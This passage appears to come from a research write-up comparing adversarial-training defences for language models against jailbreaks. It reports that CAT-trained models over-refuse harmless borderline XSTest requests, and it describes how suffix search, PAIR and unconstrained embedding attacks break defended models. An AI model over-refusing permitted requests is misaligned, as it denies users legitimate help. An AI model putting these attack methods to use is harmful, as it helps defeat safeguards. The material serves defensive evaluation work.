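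Averaging the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless ones answered roughly combines the two results. A model that refuses everything scores 50. If a harmful request counts as blocked only when all seven kinds of prompt fail, CAT scores 41 on Zephyr and about 30 to 33 on the other three models, while the original models score 49 to 54 and MixAT scores 58 to 80. This is a severe test, since XSTest consists of borderline requests and few attackers would try all seven kinds of prompt. Against suffix search alone, CAT raises Qwen2.5-14B's score from 65 to 74.

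### Why the results look better than BERT's

Larger shifts explain little of the difference. If CAT moves each token of a 20-token request by 5% of an embedding's length, the total shift is about 22% of one embedding's length. FreeLB's gradient steps move a text by roughly 4% to 16% of the length of a typical BERT embedding. CAT's shifts are somewhat larger, but still only about a quarter the size of a word swap in BERT. FAT, with a radius in FreeLB's usual range, also made BERT far more robust than FreeLB did.

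The refusal target probably matters more. A sentiment test includes both positive and negative reviews, so a classifier biased towards "negative" gains on some and loses on others. A jailbreak test includes only requests that the model should refuse, so any bias towards refusal counts as robustness, and refusals of harmless requests show up only in a separate test. The XSTest results show that CAT's bias is large. But over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had become more cautious about everything should also have resisted PAIR.

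Some of the attacks may also be poorly suited to these models. Suffix search looks for a string that makes a particular compliant answer likely, and CAT trains the model to make such answers unlikely. An attacker who knew this could aim for a different answer. Xhonneux and colleagues tried an attack that its developers call adaptive, which succeeded on every request with the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after training. However, they ran it with its published commands and did not adapt it to CAT.

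With no limit on how far it could shift the embeddings, a gradient search still broke every defended model. This suggests that training had not merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. The same attack threatens any model whose parameters are public, because anyone who can run such a model can change its embeddings directly, without having to find a prompt.

Results for the same attack vary widely between studies. PAIR succeeded against CAT-trained Zephyr 10% of the time in Xhonneux and colleagues' test and 42.5% when Dékány and colleagues attacked the released model. Against CAT-trained Mistral, it succeeded 77.5% of the time in the 2024 test and 12.2% in Fu and Wang's, which used a later version of Mistral. PAIR also succeeded less often against the undefended model in Fu and Wang's test, 56% of the time compared with 90% in the 2024 test, so part of the apparent robustness in Fu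 and Wang's result comes from a weaker attack or a different starting model.
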